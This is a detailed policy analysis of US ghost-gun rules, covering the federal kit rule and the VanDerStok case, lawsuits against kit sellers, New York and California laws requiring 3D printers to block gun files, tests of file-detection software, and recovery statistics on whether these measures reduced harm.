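A company that sells a covered product needs a federal licence. It must put a serial number on the product, keep a record of the sale and make sure the buyer passes a background check, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Customers can still get a kit and build the gun at home, but they can no longer buy the kit anonymously.

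The rule places few limits on home gunsmiths themselves. People who may legally own a gun may still make one for personal use with a 3D printer or other tools, as long as the gun is detectable. They don't have to give it a serial number unless they go into business, but a licensed dealer who later takes the gun into stock must add one.

### Bondi v. VanDerStok

Kit companies, gun owners and gun-rights groups challenged the rule before it took effect. Judge Reed O'Connor, in Texas, struck it down in 2023, and the Fifth Circuit largely agreed. Engelhardt (2023), writing for the appeals court, reasoned that an earlier federal law had covered gun parts in general, that Congress had dropped most of them in 1968, and that ATF was now adding them back.

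On March 26, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion relied on how people name manufactured things. Someone may call a new IKEA purchase a "table" while it is still in pieces, because the word describes what the object is for. Similarly, "weapon" can include a kit whose obvious purpose is to become a gun. Gorsuch's main example was a Polymer80 kit that a person who had never used one made into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos.

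The statute supported this reading because it lists starter guns as weapons, although a starter gun needs work before it can fire a bullet. Gorsuch applied similar reasoning to frames and noted that ATF had for decades treated some incomplete ones as covered. The ABA Journal quoted his conclusion that ATF may regulate "some weapon parts kits and unfinished frames or receivers".

The word "some" matters because the challengers had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole rather than its use against a particular product. The Independent Institute, which has published criticism of the rule, notes that the majority held that such a challenge fails if the rule is valid for at least some products. The Court didn't decide how much work a kit can require before it stops being a weapon.

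Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented separately. Thomas argued that an unfinished frame isn't a frame and that a box of parts isn't a weapon. Congress had written "readily be converted" into the clause on weapons but left it out of the clause on frames, and Thomas thought courts should respect the difference. He also warned that, under the same logic, ordinary AR-15 rifles could count as machine guns under a related law if someone could readily convert them. The majority replied that the related law has different wording. Alito objected that the Court had used a demanding test for facial challenges that the parties had not argued for.

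Thomas has a good point about the missing words. But his reading would let a company avoid the Act by leaving its customers a few minutes' work, and Congress probably did not want a licensing system so easy to escape.

### The rule under the Trump administration

The Trump administration ordered a review of gun regulations but kept defending the rule in court. ATF proposed or completed many changes in 2026 but left the definitions in this rule alone. ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated in May, states that legal reviews of "more technically challenging rules" were continuing and that any change would go through public comment. As of November 16, ATF's *Repeal* page did not list the rule among its planned and completed repeals. ATF has proposed a smaller change to the same rule. Dealers would have to keep sales records for 20 or 30 years instead of indefinitely, according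 to Mondaq's *ATF announces historic firearms regulatory reform package emphasizing modernization and burden reduction*.

The more serious threat to the rule has come from O'Connor. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation returned to his court with constitutional claims the Supreme Court hadn't considered, and he ruled for them on August 17, 2026. He found the terms "readily" and "clearly identifiable" too vague for anyone to know when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a regulated part. He also held that the rule violates the Second Amendment. The government had compared the rule with colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder, but O'Connor said those laws were meant to prevent accidents, not to make guns traceable. According to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026), he called home gun-making "foundational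 to establishing our Nation".

O'Connor's injunction protects only Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's members, not gun buyers and sellers nationwide, and it covers four Defense Distributed products, according to Josh C in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*. But it extends to future members, so a customer may be able to gain its protection by joining the foundation. In late August the administration was still considering whether to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026).

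Four days after O'Connor's ruling, the Ninth Circuit dismissed a lawsuit over the rule by California and the gun-control group Giffords, which had argued that ATF was too lenient on AR-15-type receivers. A lower court had agreed with them in 2024. The three appeals judges held unanimously that California and Giffords hadn't shown that ATF's policy harmed them, without deciding whether ATF was right. The exception for receivers sold without tools therefore survives.

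ATF used to tell companies where the legal limit was, and they designed products to stay within it. Its new approach is harder to design around, but ATF has to defend it against complaints that nobody can tell what is legal. A government would face similar workarounds if it regulated AI models above a fixed amount of training computation, and similar complaints if it regulated models that users could "readily" make dangerous.

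### Polymer80 and lawsuits against sellers

Polymer80, a Nevada company, was the largest maker of pistol kits. It joined the challenge to the federal rule but went out of business before the Supreme Court ruled.

Cities had been suing Polymer80 for years. The District of Columbia won a judgment of about $4 million in 2022. Los Angeles settled in 2023 for $5 million, including $1 million from the company's two founders, and Polymer80 agreed to stop selling kits without serial numbers and background checks in California. Baltimore settled for $1.2 million in early 2024, and Polymer80 closed later that year. The lawsuits, the federal rule and new state bans all affected the company at about the same time, so it's hard to say which mattered most. Together they put a market leader out of business, which no restriction on gun files has done.

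A 2005 federal law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, blocks most suits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with their products. It makes an exception for companies that knowingly break a statute on selling or marketing guns, so several states have passed statutes that fit the exception. New York's 2021 statute requires gun businesses to take reasonable precautions against illegal sales and misuse. On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear an industry challenge to it, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. This left in place a ruling that the statute is valid on its face, though a company can still contest how New York applies it.

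New York's attorney general has used the statute against kit distributors, alleging that they sold tens of thousands of unfinished frames and receivers to New Yorkers. One of them, Indie Guns, allegedly advertised its products as "UNSERIALIZED UNREGISTERED UNTRACEABLE". Such advertising makes it hard for a seller to argue that it intended its products for ordinary hobbyists.

New Jersey started earlier, filing a lawsuit in 2019 after an undercover investigator bought a ghost gun by mail. New Jersey Division of Consumer Affairs' *AG Grewal Files First State Lawsuit Against “Ghost Gun” Company* (2019) described it as the first such suit by a state. In December 2023 the state sued two Pennsylvania companies, the kit seller JSD Supply and the gun-show operator Eagle Shows, and both ended up in bankruptcy.

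In July 2026 New Jersey sued their owner, Jordan Vinroe, personally. According to WRNJ Radio's *New Jersey sues Pennsylvania gun show operator over alleged ghost gun sales*, the state alleges that Vinroe held shows just across the border and advertised them on billboards along the New Jersey Turnpike. It says police arrested dozens of residents on their way home with parts. It also alleges that Vinroe used bankruptcy to avoid liability while the shows continued under a new name, Eastern Gun Expo, with the same locations, schedule and phone number. New Jersey wants damages and a court order to stop the sales. A court has yet to rule on the allegations.

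If they are, the business may continue after the company is closed. But a gun show needs a hall, a date and customers who know where to go, so investigators could find the business again much more easily than they could find everyone who has a copy of a file.

### State laws on guns without serial numbers

Federal law lets most adults make and keep an unmarked gun, but some states don't. Eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require a serial number on them, according to an Everytown count cited in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026). Many of these laws also cover kits and unfinished frames. The state laws would still apply if ATF repealed its rule or O'Connor's vagueness reasoning prevailed on appeal, although a broad Second Amendment ruling could endanger them too.

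Nevada banned unfinished frames without serial numbers in 2021. Polymer80 challenged the law as vague, and a trial judge found its definition too unclear to enforce. The Nevada Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2024, holding that the words had ordinary meanings that people could understand. O'Connor reached the opposite conclusion about different wording, so a lot may depend on how carefully legislators define the part.

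A possession law also lets police act on a gun that nobody sold. If they find an unmarked pistol in a car, they can charge the owner without proving where it came from, but they are unlikely to learn about the gun before then. The National Rifle Association's John Commerford told Lieb that restrictions on home-made guns affect only "responsible Americans" who follow the law. He may be largely right about people who print guns in secret to commit crimes, but companies would find the restrictions much harder to evade because they have to sell openly to find customers.

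### Pistols that are easy to convert

Some states have applied the same approach to conversion devices. Federal law already treats these devices as machine guns, but they are small, cheap and easy to print. They are useless without a compatible pistol, which comes from a factory and passes through a licensed dealer.

A California law signed in October 2025 bans dealers from selling certain semi-automatic pistols that someone can make automatic with a conversion device and ordinary household tools. The ban has a start date of July 1, 2026, and mainly affects Glocks and pistols with a similar mechanism. People who already own one may keep it. Chicago had sued Glock in 2024 over how easily criminals could convert its pistols, and New Jersey and Minnesota also sued that December. Soon after California passed its law, Glock announced that it would discontinue many of its models. The company called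 this a business decision, but the law and the lawsuits gave it good reason to change its designs.

Redesigning a pistol could make existing files for conversion devices useless for new guns without restricting the files. The redesign wouldn't affect the millions of pistols already in circulation, and someone may design a device to fit the new model. Any benefit would therefore grow slowly, as old guns wear out or police seize them.

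### What rules on sales reach, and what they miss

A company that sells thousands of kits needs a factory, stock, a way to take payments and a carrier. Each sale uses up a kit, so the company has to keep making and shipping more. Its records can identify customers, and a court can seize its assets. A publisher of gun files needs almost none of this, and its files can keep spreading after it shuts down. Cash sales at gun shows leave fewer records than online orders, but someone still has to bring the kits.

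Rules on sales also avoid the First Amendment dispute over gun files, because a plastic frame isn't speech. But they face a Second Amendment dispute, as O'Connor's ruling shows.

The federal rule's biggest omission is frames printed from scratch. The printer plastic is exempt as raw material, and the finished frame never passes through a seller who could mark it or check the maker's background. The same is true of receivers milled from a block of metal. The rule thus removed the easiest way to get an untraceable gun but left a harder one open. The extra work of printing will deter some former kit customers. For the rest, the kit rules make gun files more valuable than they were when people could buy a nearly finished frame by mail.

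## Laws that require 3D printers to block gun parts

New York and California passed laws in 2026 to stop people from printing the guns that the federal kit rule doesn't cover. Once the laws take full effect, sellers in the two states may offer only 3D printers that check each print job and refuse to make guns or certain gun parts. Neither sales ban has a fixed start date, and either might never take effect if the technology isn't judged good enough.

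### New York's law

New York put its requirement in the budget law of May 27, along with a new offence of sharing gun files. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the main definitions. A printer must have technology "capable of ensuring" that it won't start a job until an algorithm has determined from the file that the job wouldn't produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers, major components and conversion devices.

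The law covers any machine that makes an object from a digital file, whether by adding material or cutting it away, so computer-controlled mills count as printers. EFF objected that bills like this would apply even to chocolate printers.

Several steps come before the sales ban:

- Within 90 days of the law taking effect, state agencies and the State University of New York convene a working group of experts.
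- Within a year of convening, the group recommends minimum standards for blocking technology.
- Within nine months of the recommendations, the state issues rules.
- One year after the rules, the sales ban begins.

Counting from May 27, the process would run until late May 2029 if everyone uses all the time allowed. But if the working group reports that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group reverses that finding, and the law sets no date for it to reconsider.

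The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans the sale of 3D printers that don't block gun parts. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. A court can also impose a penalty of $5,000 per product, but only on a "gun industry member", which may not include an ordinary printer shop. The only exemption is for buyers who have both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence and who first get the attorney general's written approval, so other buyers, such as dentists who print crowns, will need a printer that checks for guns.

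### California's law

California's AB 2047 became law on September 26 as Chapter 461. When the legislature passed the bill, Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) described it as requiring consumer 3D printers to include blocking technology. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), is much more conditional than that description.

Starting no later than July 1, 2027, the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM International has published a standard for blocking technology. ASTM is a private organization that develops technical standards by consensus. The department has to act only if ASTM publishes a standard demonstrating that blocking is feasible. It then has 24 months to publish its own requirements, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If ASTM has published nothing by July 1, 2029, the department can stop checking.

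Staff of the California Senate Committee on Public Safety (2026) had heard that ASTM would publish its standard a few months before September 2028. If it does, and the department uses its full 24 months, the ban would start around the middle of 2031. If ASTM publishes the standard a little over a year late, the ban may never take effect.

In June, the bill set a start date of December 1, 2029, imposed civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns. Legislators had removed all three provisions by the end of August. An amendment on August 17 also dropped the sales ban, and another on August 28 restored it, according to official summaries collected in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). The final text bans the sale of printers without the blocking technology but sets no penalty. Prosecutors could probably enforce the ban through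 the state's unfair-competition law, which they are using against the Gatalog Foundation.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen first | A working group recommends standards and doesn't find blocking infeasible | ASTM publishes a standard that shows blocking is feasible |
| Likely start of the sales ban | About May 2029 if every step takes the full time | About mid-2031 if ASTM publishes in mid-2028 and the state takes the full time |
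| Machines | 3D printers and computer-controlled mills | 3D printers |
| What the machine must refuse to make | Guns, major components, unfinished frames and receivers, conversion devices | Guns and conversion devices |
| Exemption in the text | Licensed gunsmiths, with approval | Printers used only for entertainment props |

Neither state requires people to replace or update a printer they already own. The printer laws also don't make it an offence to remove the blocking software, although unlicensed people who print guns can face charges in both states.

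### How software could recognize a gun part

A printer could check files against a list of known gun files, as a website can. The simplest way is to compute a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each file and compare it with the hashes of the listed files. This almost never flags a harmless file, but even a trivial edit changes the hash, so the edited file no longer matches.

Other software compares shapes, so it can recognize a known part in an edited file. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* has the most useful test results. The researchers disguised 28 designs for conversion devices that fit Glock pistols, using methods someone might try to get past a filter. They then tested four detectors on about 4,000 of the disguised devices and 1,000 harmless files.

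| Detector | What it compares or examines | Score | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact file matching | The file's hash | 0.50 | 1 millisecond |
| Geometric signature | How the shape would naturally vibrate, which stays the same if someone rotates it | 1.0000 | 107 milliseconds |
| AI using images | Pictures of the object from many angles | 0.9989 | 119 milliseconds |
| AI using points | A sample of points on the object's surface | 0.9938 | 46 milliseconds |

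The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen device as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless file, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The geometric signature missed two devices and flagged no harmless files.

In the Columbia test, no disguise brought any of the three shape-based detectors below about 99%. This result counts against part of Weinberg's (2026) February argument against the laws. Weinberg, who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, wrote that small changes to a file would defeat matching by shape as well as by hash. Roscoe, Hovany and colleagues (2026), in *SAMS*, also suggested that enough small changes might fool AI recognition, though they didn't test this.

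The Columbia researchers concluded that "the technology is there", but they tested a narrow task. All the devices were versions of designs in the detectors' catalogue, and the researchers acknowledge that the detectors would miss a genuinely new design. They expect the methods to work on other gun parts but haven't shown it. They found no false alarms in 1,000 files, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

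Recognizing a new design is harder because the software has to work out what a part is for. Weinberg points out that a gun's safety switch looks a lot like a switch for a door, and even expensive engineering software can't tell whether a spring belongs in a shock absorber or a catapult. In *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, Farrar mentions that pipes and hooks also resemble gun parts.

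A printer could also check the machine instructions it receives. These describe the nozzle's path rather than the finished object, and they are long. EFF's example, a simple rectangular part, takes 173,490 lines. *C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) turned such instructions into pictures and trained a neural network to sort them into ten classes, including pistols, toy guns, cups and horses. The network was right 92.1% of the time with one view of each object and 93.6% with three.

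Li and colleagues also simulated cameras photographing an object as it was printed. Accuracy fell to 78.4%, and the software needed an average of about 71 images to decide, out of roughly 100 for a typical print, by which time most of the part would already exist. Both experiments used only 22 models, and the test pictures showed the same models as the training pictures, often from different angles. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the software would handle an unfamiliar gun or cup.

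Companies have also been working on detection. According to *Daring AM*, the printing platform 3DPrinterOS developed an algorithm with Montclair State University, and Print&Go launched a blocking product called 3D GUN'T. Legislators in several states have cited 3D GUN'T as a solution, but the trade site All3DP could find only a 2024 press release about it.

### Ten million print jobs

Most of the objects that even an accurate detector blocks can be harmless, because gun parts are a small share of what people print. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a state run 10 million print jobs in a year, of which 100 are gun parts. A detector that catches 99% of gun parts and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would block 99 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects, so only about one block in 100 would be correct.

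The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The Columbia researchers suggest that a detector fit for general use should wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless files and miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 gun parts. At exactly those rates, a detector would block all or nearly all of the 100 gun parts and about 1,000 harmless objects, so about 1 in 11 blocked objects would be a gun part.

Blocking only exact copies of known gun files almost eliminates the false alarms but misses more guns. If 40 of the 100 gun jobs used unaltered files from the list, exact matching would block those 40 and miss the other 60. It would miss more as people learned to edit their files.

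Matching known designs by shape could do better. Suppose 80 of the 100 gun-part jobs used a known design, edited or not, and the detector caught 99% of those while wrongly flagging one harmless job in a million. It would block about 79 gun parts and 10 harmless objects. That looks like a reasonable trade, but nobody has demonstrated such a low false-alarm rate. To be fairly confident of it, a tester would have to run about three million harmless files without a false alarm.

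At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a hobbyist who prints 100 objects a year would have a job wrongly blocked about once a decade. But the errors wouldn't be spread evenly. Printago, which makes software for businesses that run many printers, expects trouble for customers who make props, toys and tabletop miniatures with tiny cannons. If the software mistook a toy for a gun part, a shop printing 500 copies could have all 500 jobs blocked. Thingiverse has a person review each design its software flags, but the New York and California laws don't require such a review before a printer refuses a job.

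The people who write the standards will have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. California's June version called for limits on both missed gun parts and wrongly blocked prints, and barred the standards from requiring perfect detection. The final text leaves these decisions to ASTM and the state. Both states define blocking technology as "capable of ensuring" that a printer won't make a gun. Read literally, that definition requires a guarantee that no detector can provide.

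A detector that recognizes known designs also needs an up-to-date collection of gun files. New York authorizes a state library that printer makers and other approved developers can use, which includes scans of guns that police have seized. California has a 2023 law against distributing gun files but exempts people who share them solely to develop or test blocking technology.

### Where the check would run

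The Columbia researchers assumed that the detector would have the complete 3D model, which is normally available in the slicer, the program that turns a shape into instructions for the printer. They ran everything on a laptop, so an ordinary computer could do the check without sending the file anywhere.

However, both laws require the printer to block the job. If the check happens in a slicer, the printer must reject instructions from any slicer that doesn't perform it. One option in California's June version was a printer that accepts jobs from only one approved program, which would exclude the independent and open-source programs that many owners use.

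The alternative is to check inside the printer, which may receive only the machine instructions. According to Weinberg, printers don't have the processing power to analyse shapes, and adding it would greatly change their cost. A manufacturer could run the analysis on its own servers, but then the printer would need an internet connection and the company would receive its customers' designs.

Owners can also replace the software. Most printers run on open-source code, which anyone may modify, and people can build a printer from widely available parts. Weinberg contrasts this with paper printers that won't copy banknotes. A few companies make most of those, keep their software secret and discourage tampering. With 3D printers, one programmer could remove the check and share the result. Some popular open-source programs might also leave it out by default, so their users would avoid it without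 trying to.

### Whether extra effort is enough

Farrar describes supporters as betting that most would-be gun makers will give up if their printer blocks gun parts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) quotes Everytown's argument that the state should use technology to stop gun printing at its source, since existing laws mostly punish people afterwards. Everytown's examples include a San Jose teenager arrested with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. The California Police Chiefs Association also wanted to prevent production rather than rely on later prosecutions.

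3D printing seems to account for a growing share of ghost guns. According to Students Demand Action, which supported New York's law, four of the nearly 600 ghost guns that New York City police recovered in 2022 were 3D-printed. By 2024, the share was nearly a quarter.

As with takedowns, the supporters' assumption is more plausible for conversion devices than for complete guns. The Columbia detectors were also very good at recognizing these devices. Someone determined to print a complete gun could install different software, use an older printer or buy a printer in another state.

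Buying elsewhere would get harder if manufacturers put the technology in every printer they sell. Farrar thinks New York and California are big enough markets to push them to do so. That would make the laws more effective, but people in states that never passed them would also bear the costs. The California Rifle and Pistol Association predicted higher prices and less innovation by small businesses, but it did not give the Judiciary Committee an estimate of the price increase.

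Critics also worry about privacy. EFF called New York's proposal "mandated surveillance" because software would scan every design a person prints. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told California legislators that printers are too weak to scan designs themselves, so manufacturers would have to see customers' files. The Columbia results weaken this claim, since a home computer can do the scanning. Privacy then depends on how the standards are written. Requiring files to stay on the owner's computer would address much of the objection, but neither law does this.

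The same software could later block other things. Farrar reports fears that companies would use it to block unauthorized repair parts, or that governments would block protest items such as the printed whistles people carried at demonstrations against immigration enforcement. There are no current plans for either, but adding a new category would be much easier once the software was in place.

Courts may have to consider the laws. In June, the Judiciary Committee's staff thought it unclear whether the First Amendment applies to a requirement that printers contain certain software. They saw little Second Amendment risk, since the bill regulated sales of machines rather than guns. Two months later, Judge O'Connor ruled against the federal kit rule. Printer makers or gun owners could cite that ruling against both states, although it doesn't bind courts in either.

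## Whether any of these measures reduced harm

Nobody can yet measure the effect of the printer laws, because neither state's sales ban has begun. The older measures have had time to work. By 2023, police in many places were finding fewer ghost guns than at the peak a year or two earlier, and the rules on kits probably explain part of the decline. It is much less clear whether those rules saved any lives.

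The evidence on whether these measures reduced harm is far from convincing, and most of it consists of police counts of recovered guns. A convincing study would count deaths or injuries, which the measures are meant to prevent. It would compare places that adopted a measure with similar places that didn't, because gun violence rises and falls for many other reasons. It would also separate printed guns from kit guns, since a ban on sharing files doesn't affect frames bought by mail.

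### What the federal count includes

The most quoted figures, from ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis*, show that police reported recovering 1,629 suspected ghost guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, about 17 times as many. The total traces ATF processed rose only 56% over the same period, so the general growth of tracing explains little of the increase. Ghost guns made up only 4% of the crime guns that police recovered and traced from 2017 to 2023, according to Everytown (2026).

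This count includes guns whether or not they were used to hurt anyone. Most entries come from cases of illegal possession or carrying, or from investigations that police hadn't classified further, and some are guns that officers found. ATF linked the 92,702 ghost guns reported over the seven years to about 1,692 homicides and attempted homicides and 4,106 other violent crimes, which together equal about 6% of the number of guns.

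The count also includes conversion devices. Subtracting them changes the picture for 2023.

| Year | Ghost guns reported to ATF | Conversion devices among them | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The published total rose slightly in 2023, the first full year of the federal kit rule, while the total excluding conversion devices fell by about 11%. That fall is weak evidence because the report's counts are inconsistent. The yearly figures show 8,740 conversion devices for 2022 and 2023 together, but a breakdown by type lists only 6,296 machine guns, machine-gun parts and conversion devices combined for the same two years.

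Some of the state figures are odd too. North Dakota reported 17 ghost guns from 2017 to 2021 and 998 in the next two years. Nearly all of the 998 must have been conversion devices, since the state accounts for 980 of those. One large seizure or a batch of late reports seems a more likely explanation than a sudden crime wave in one of the least populous states.

Some of the national rise comes from better recording, but how much is unknown. ATF attributes the increase both to more ghost guns and to greater awareness among police, and believes that police recover many ghost guns they never report. *The Proliferation of Ghost Guns* (National Police Foundation, 2021) drew on interviews with 24 police agencies and found that awareness and planning grew as recoveries did. New York State recorded 44 ghost guns in 2018 and 637 in 2021, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2022), but 2018 was the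 first year the state reported them.

A law meant to reduce ghost guns can increase the number recorded, because once an unmarked gun is illegal in itself, police have a reason to seize and record it. California has required owners to get serial numbers for home-made guns since 2019. The peer-reviewed *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* estimates that ghost guns reached about 20% of the state's crime guns by 2021, but cautions that enforcement of that requirement may explain some of the growth.

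### Printed guns and conversion devices

ATF's report doesn't show how many of the 27,490 ghost guns came from 3D printers, as Lieb points out. The best substitute is Everytown's survey of city police departments. The twenty cities that supplied five years of figures recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025), a National Public Radio report.

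Everytown rounds this up to a 1,000% increase. The exact figure is 916%, about a tenfold rise in four years. The wider survey covered nearly 350,000 crime guns from 52 cities, and even 325 printed guns in a year is a tiny fraction of the guns those cities recover.

New York City had one of the sharpest increases, from 33 printed guns in 2023 to 123 in 2024. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the NYPD told the city in a report that it lacked the capacity to separate printed guns from other ghost guns. Someone has to examine each frame to tell how it was made, so a department that starts checking will find more printed guns.

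Conversion devices have also spread quickly. Everytown (2025) found that recoveries of the type that fits Glock pistols increased sevenfold between 2020 and 2024 in 17 cities with five years of data. Twenty-eight cities reported a total of more than 1,100 such recoveries in 2024. An earlier Everytown survey counted more than 560 conversion devices of all types in 20 cities in 2023, but the totals cover different cities and can't show a trend.

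None of these counts separates printed conversion devices from metal ones. ATF changed its tracing system in August 2024 to make printed devices easier to report, so later federal data may be more useful. The current figures show that the devices spread despite a long-standing federal ban, but not how many more there would have been without it or how many came from downloaded files.

Everytown's city totals stop at 2024, but its list of shootings, *Ghost Guns Recoveries and Shootings*, runs to March 2026. It includes about 40 ghost gun shootings in 2023, 22 in 2024, 21 in 2025 and four in the first three months of 2026. Seven of the 47 shootings since January 2024 involved printed guns, and four of those were fatal. The type of ghost gun is unknown in another 14.

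The fall after 2023 looks encouraging but is weak evidence. The list depends largely on news reports and court papers, and it must miss most cases, since ATF's figures imply about 240 homicides and attempted homicides a year. Reporters may also have lost interest in ghost guns as they became familiar. The list is more useful for showing how small a share of gun homicides involve printed guns. Even if it misses nine printed-gun killings out of ten, there would have been about 40 in just over two years, in a country with many thousands of gun homicides a year.

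### Recoveries before and after the kit rules

California has the longest and most detailed record of ghost guns. The state counted 3 in 2013, 1,572 in 2019 and 10,877 in 2021. The number fell to 10,098 in 2022 and 8,340 in 2023, 23% below the peak.

ATF, by contrast, reports that California averaged 102% more ghost guns a year in 2022 and 2023 than in the previous five years. Both this increase and the decline described above are correct, because they use different baselines, and ATF's includes years when ghost guns were rare.

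Most cities with published figures also recorded a fall in 2023. The counts in the table come from The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, and from Everytown. The last column shows whether ATF lists the state as having its own ghost-gun laws.

| City | 2022 | 2023 | Change | State ghost-gun law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 516 | 347 | −33% | Yes |
| Los Angeles | 1,706 | 1,232 | −28% | Yes |
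| Hartford | 58 | 37 | −36% | Yes |
| New York City | 436 | 400 | −8% | Yes |
| Philadelphia | 575 | 526 | −9% | No |
| Pittsburgh | 54 | 21 | −61% | No |
| Columbus | 31 | 43 | +39% | No |

The falls in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh can't be due to a Pennsylvania law on ghost guns, since ATF lists none. They are consistent with a national cause, such as the federal rule, the collapse of Polymer80 or the general decline in violence, but there was a rise in Columbus under the same federal rule. In California, recoveries rose in Monterey and Santa Clara counties in 2023 while they fell in most of the Bay Area, according to Piedmont Exedra's *New DOJ report shows ‘substantial progress’ in combatting ghost guns throughout state* (2024).

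These cities aren't a random sample. The Trace asked a dozen police departments for data, and several said they don't track ghost guns. Some of the other figures come from a brief in which 20 cities urged the Supreme Court to uphold the federal rule, and those cities had no reason to draw attention to an increase.

The counts are also unreliable. For New York City, Everytown's page gives 463 in 2022 and 359 in 2023, which would make the fall 22% instead of 8%. The Manhattan District Attorney's letter to Creality gives 438 for 2024, which suggests that the city soon lost most of its improvement. For Baltimore in 2021, the police counted 345, while The Baltimore Banner counted 402 using its own definition of a ghost gun. By either count, Baltimore's fall in 2023 only returned it to about its 2021 level.

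Results were less encouraging in a few states that passed laws on unfinished frames well before the federal government acted. New Jersey passed its law in November 2018, and recoveries there rose from about one a week in 2019 to one a day in 2023. Connecticut restricted sales of unfinished frames in October 2019, and recoveries in Hartford rose from 7 in 2020 to 58 in 2022 before falling.

Those laws may have prevented a steeper rise. But residents could still order kits from sellers elsewhere or drive to a gun show in another state, as New Jersey alleges many did in Pennsylvania. A state rule on a product that is easy to ship probably needs a national rule to support it.

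### Whether the rules caused the fall

Violence in general was falling at the same time. Murders surged across the country in 2020 and fell sharply in 2023 and 2024. Fewer shootings and arrests would lead police to recover fewer guns of every kind, even without a kit rule.

California's figures are the best evidence against the idea that less crime or less policing fully explains the fall in ghost gun recoveries. According to The Trace, recoveries of ordinary guns with serial numbers have stayed roughly level in the state since 2019. Ghost guns accounted for nearly all of the increase in crime guns in 2020 and 2021, and for most of the decrease since 2022. Less crime or less policing should have reduced recoveries of both kinds of gun.

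Everytown's city survey also found that police recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024. Polymer80 made more than 88% of the ghost guns with an identifiable maker that police recovered at crime scenes from 2017 to 2021. Kits from other companies may have replaced some of its guns, and Everytown credits its own campaign for part of the decline, so it isn't a neutral judge of the cause. But worse identification probably doesn't explain the fall, because police have no obvious reason to get worse at recognizing a well-known brand.

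Something specific to kits therefore seems to have changed, but it is very hard to tell which measure was responsible. California's main kit law took effect on June 30, 2022, the federal rule followed on August 24, and more state laws began on January 1, 2023. The lawsuits that helped close Polymer80 overlapped with all of them. California's first decline also came in 2022, when the main state law and the federal rule were in force for only part of the year. Recoveries should fall slowly after sales stop, because someone who made a gun from a kit in 2021 could still be carrying it in 2024.

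The federal rule applied to every state at once, so there is no comparison group of states without it. Researchers could instead compare types of gun, because the rule made an exception for AR-15-type receivers sold without tools. If the rule worked, the number of home-made pistols should have fallen more than the number of home-made rifles. ATF's published figures can't show whether this happened, because they break down gun types only for 2017–2021 and 2022–2023 as blocks, and the rule began in the middle of the second block. Yearly figures by gun type could show it.

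In the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new 'ghost gun' bans won't stop the surge*, some law enforcement officials and experts take the opposite view, that bans on ghost guns do little to stop criminals from using them. The surge in the article, in ghost guns recovered from Baltimore to Chicago to Washington, fits the years up to 2022 better than 2023, when the counts fell in Baltimore and Washington. But the officials could be right about crime even if they are wrong about the number of ghost guns, because a criminal who can't get a kit may get another gun.

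### Substitution

David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, argues that kit sales would have held up if most customers had been hobbyists, because the federal rule still lets anyone who passes a background check buy one. Sales fell steeply, which suggests that many customers wanted to avoid the check or the serial number, though the paperwork may also have put off some hobbyists. Customers who wanted to avoid the check had a reason to look for another source.

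If bought or stolen guns had fully replaced the ghost guns that police in California were no longer recovering, recoveries of guns with serial numbers should have risen by about 2,500 between 2021 and 2023. They stayed roughly level, which is evidence against complete substitution. Substitution could still have been substantial, because violence was falling and recoveries of guns with serial numbers might have fallen too if former kit customers hadn't been switching to them.

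Some people have certainly turned to printing guns. Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025) states that lawbreakers did so as kits became scarce, but it doesn't test whether the scarcity was the reason. Pucino told National Public Radio that printed guns are increasing fastest in places with the strictest gun laws. That would be expected if people print guns because other sources have become scarce, but cities in those places may also look harder for printed guns.

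Gun printing would probably have grown without any kit rule, since printers were getting cheaper and the designs were improving. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found more than 1,000 different gun designs in about 2,100 places online, according to Everytown's summary of their 2023 study. The number of new designs rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, and much of that growth came before the federal rule took effect in August 2022.

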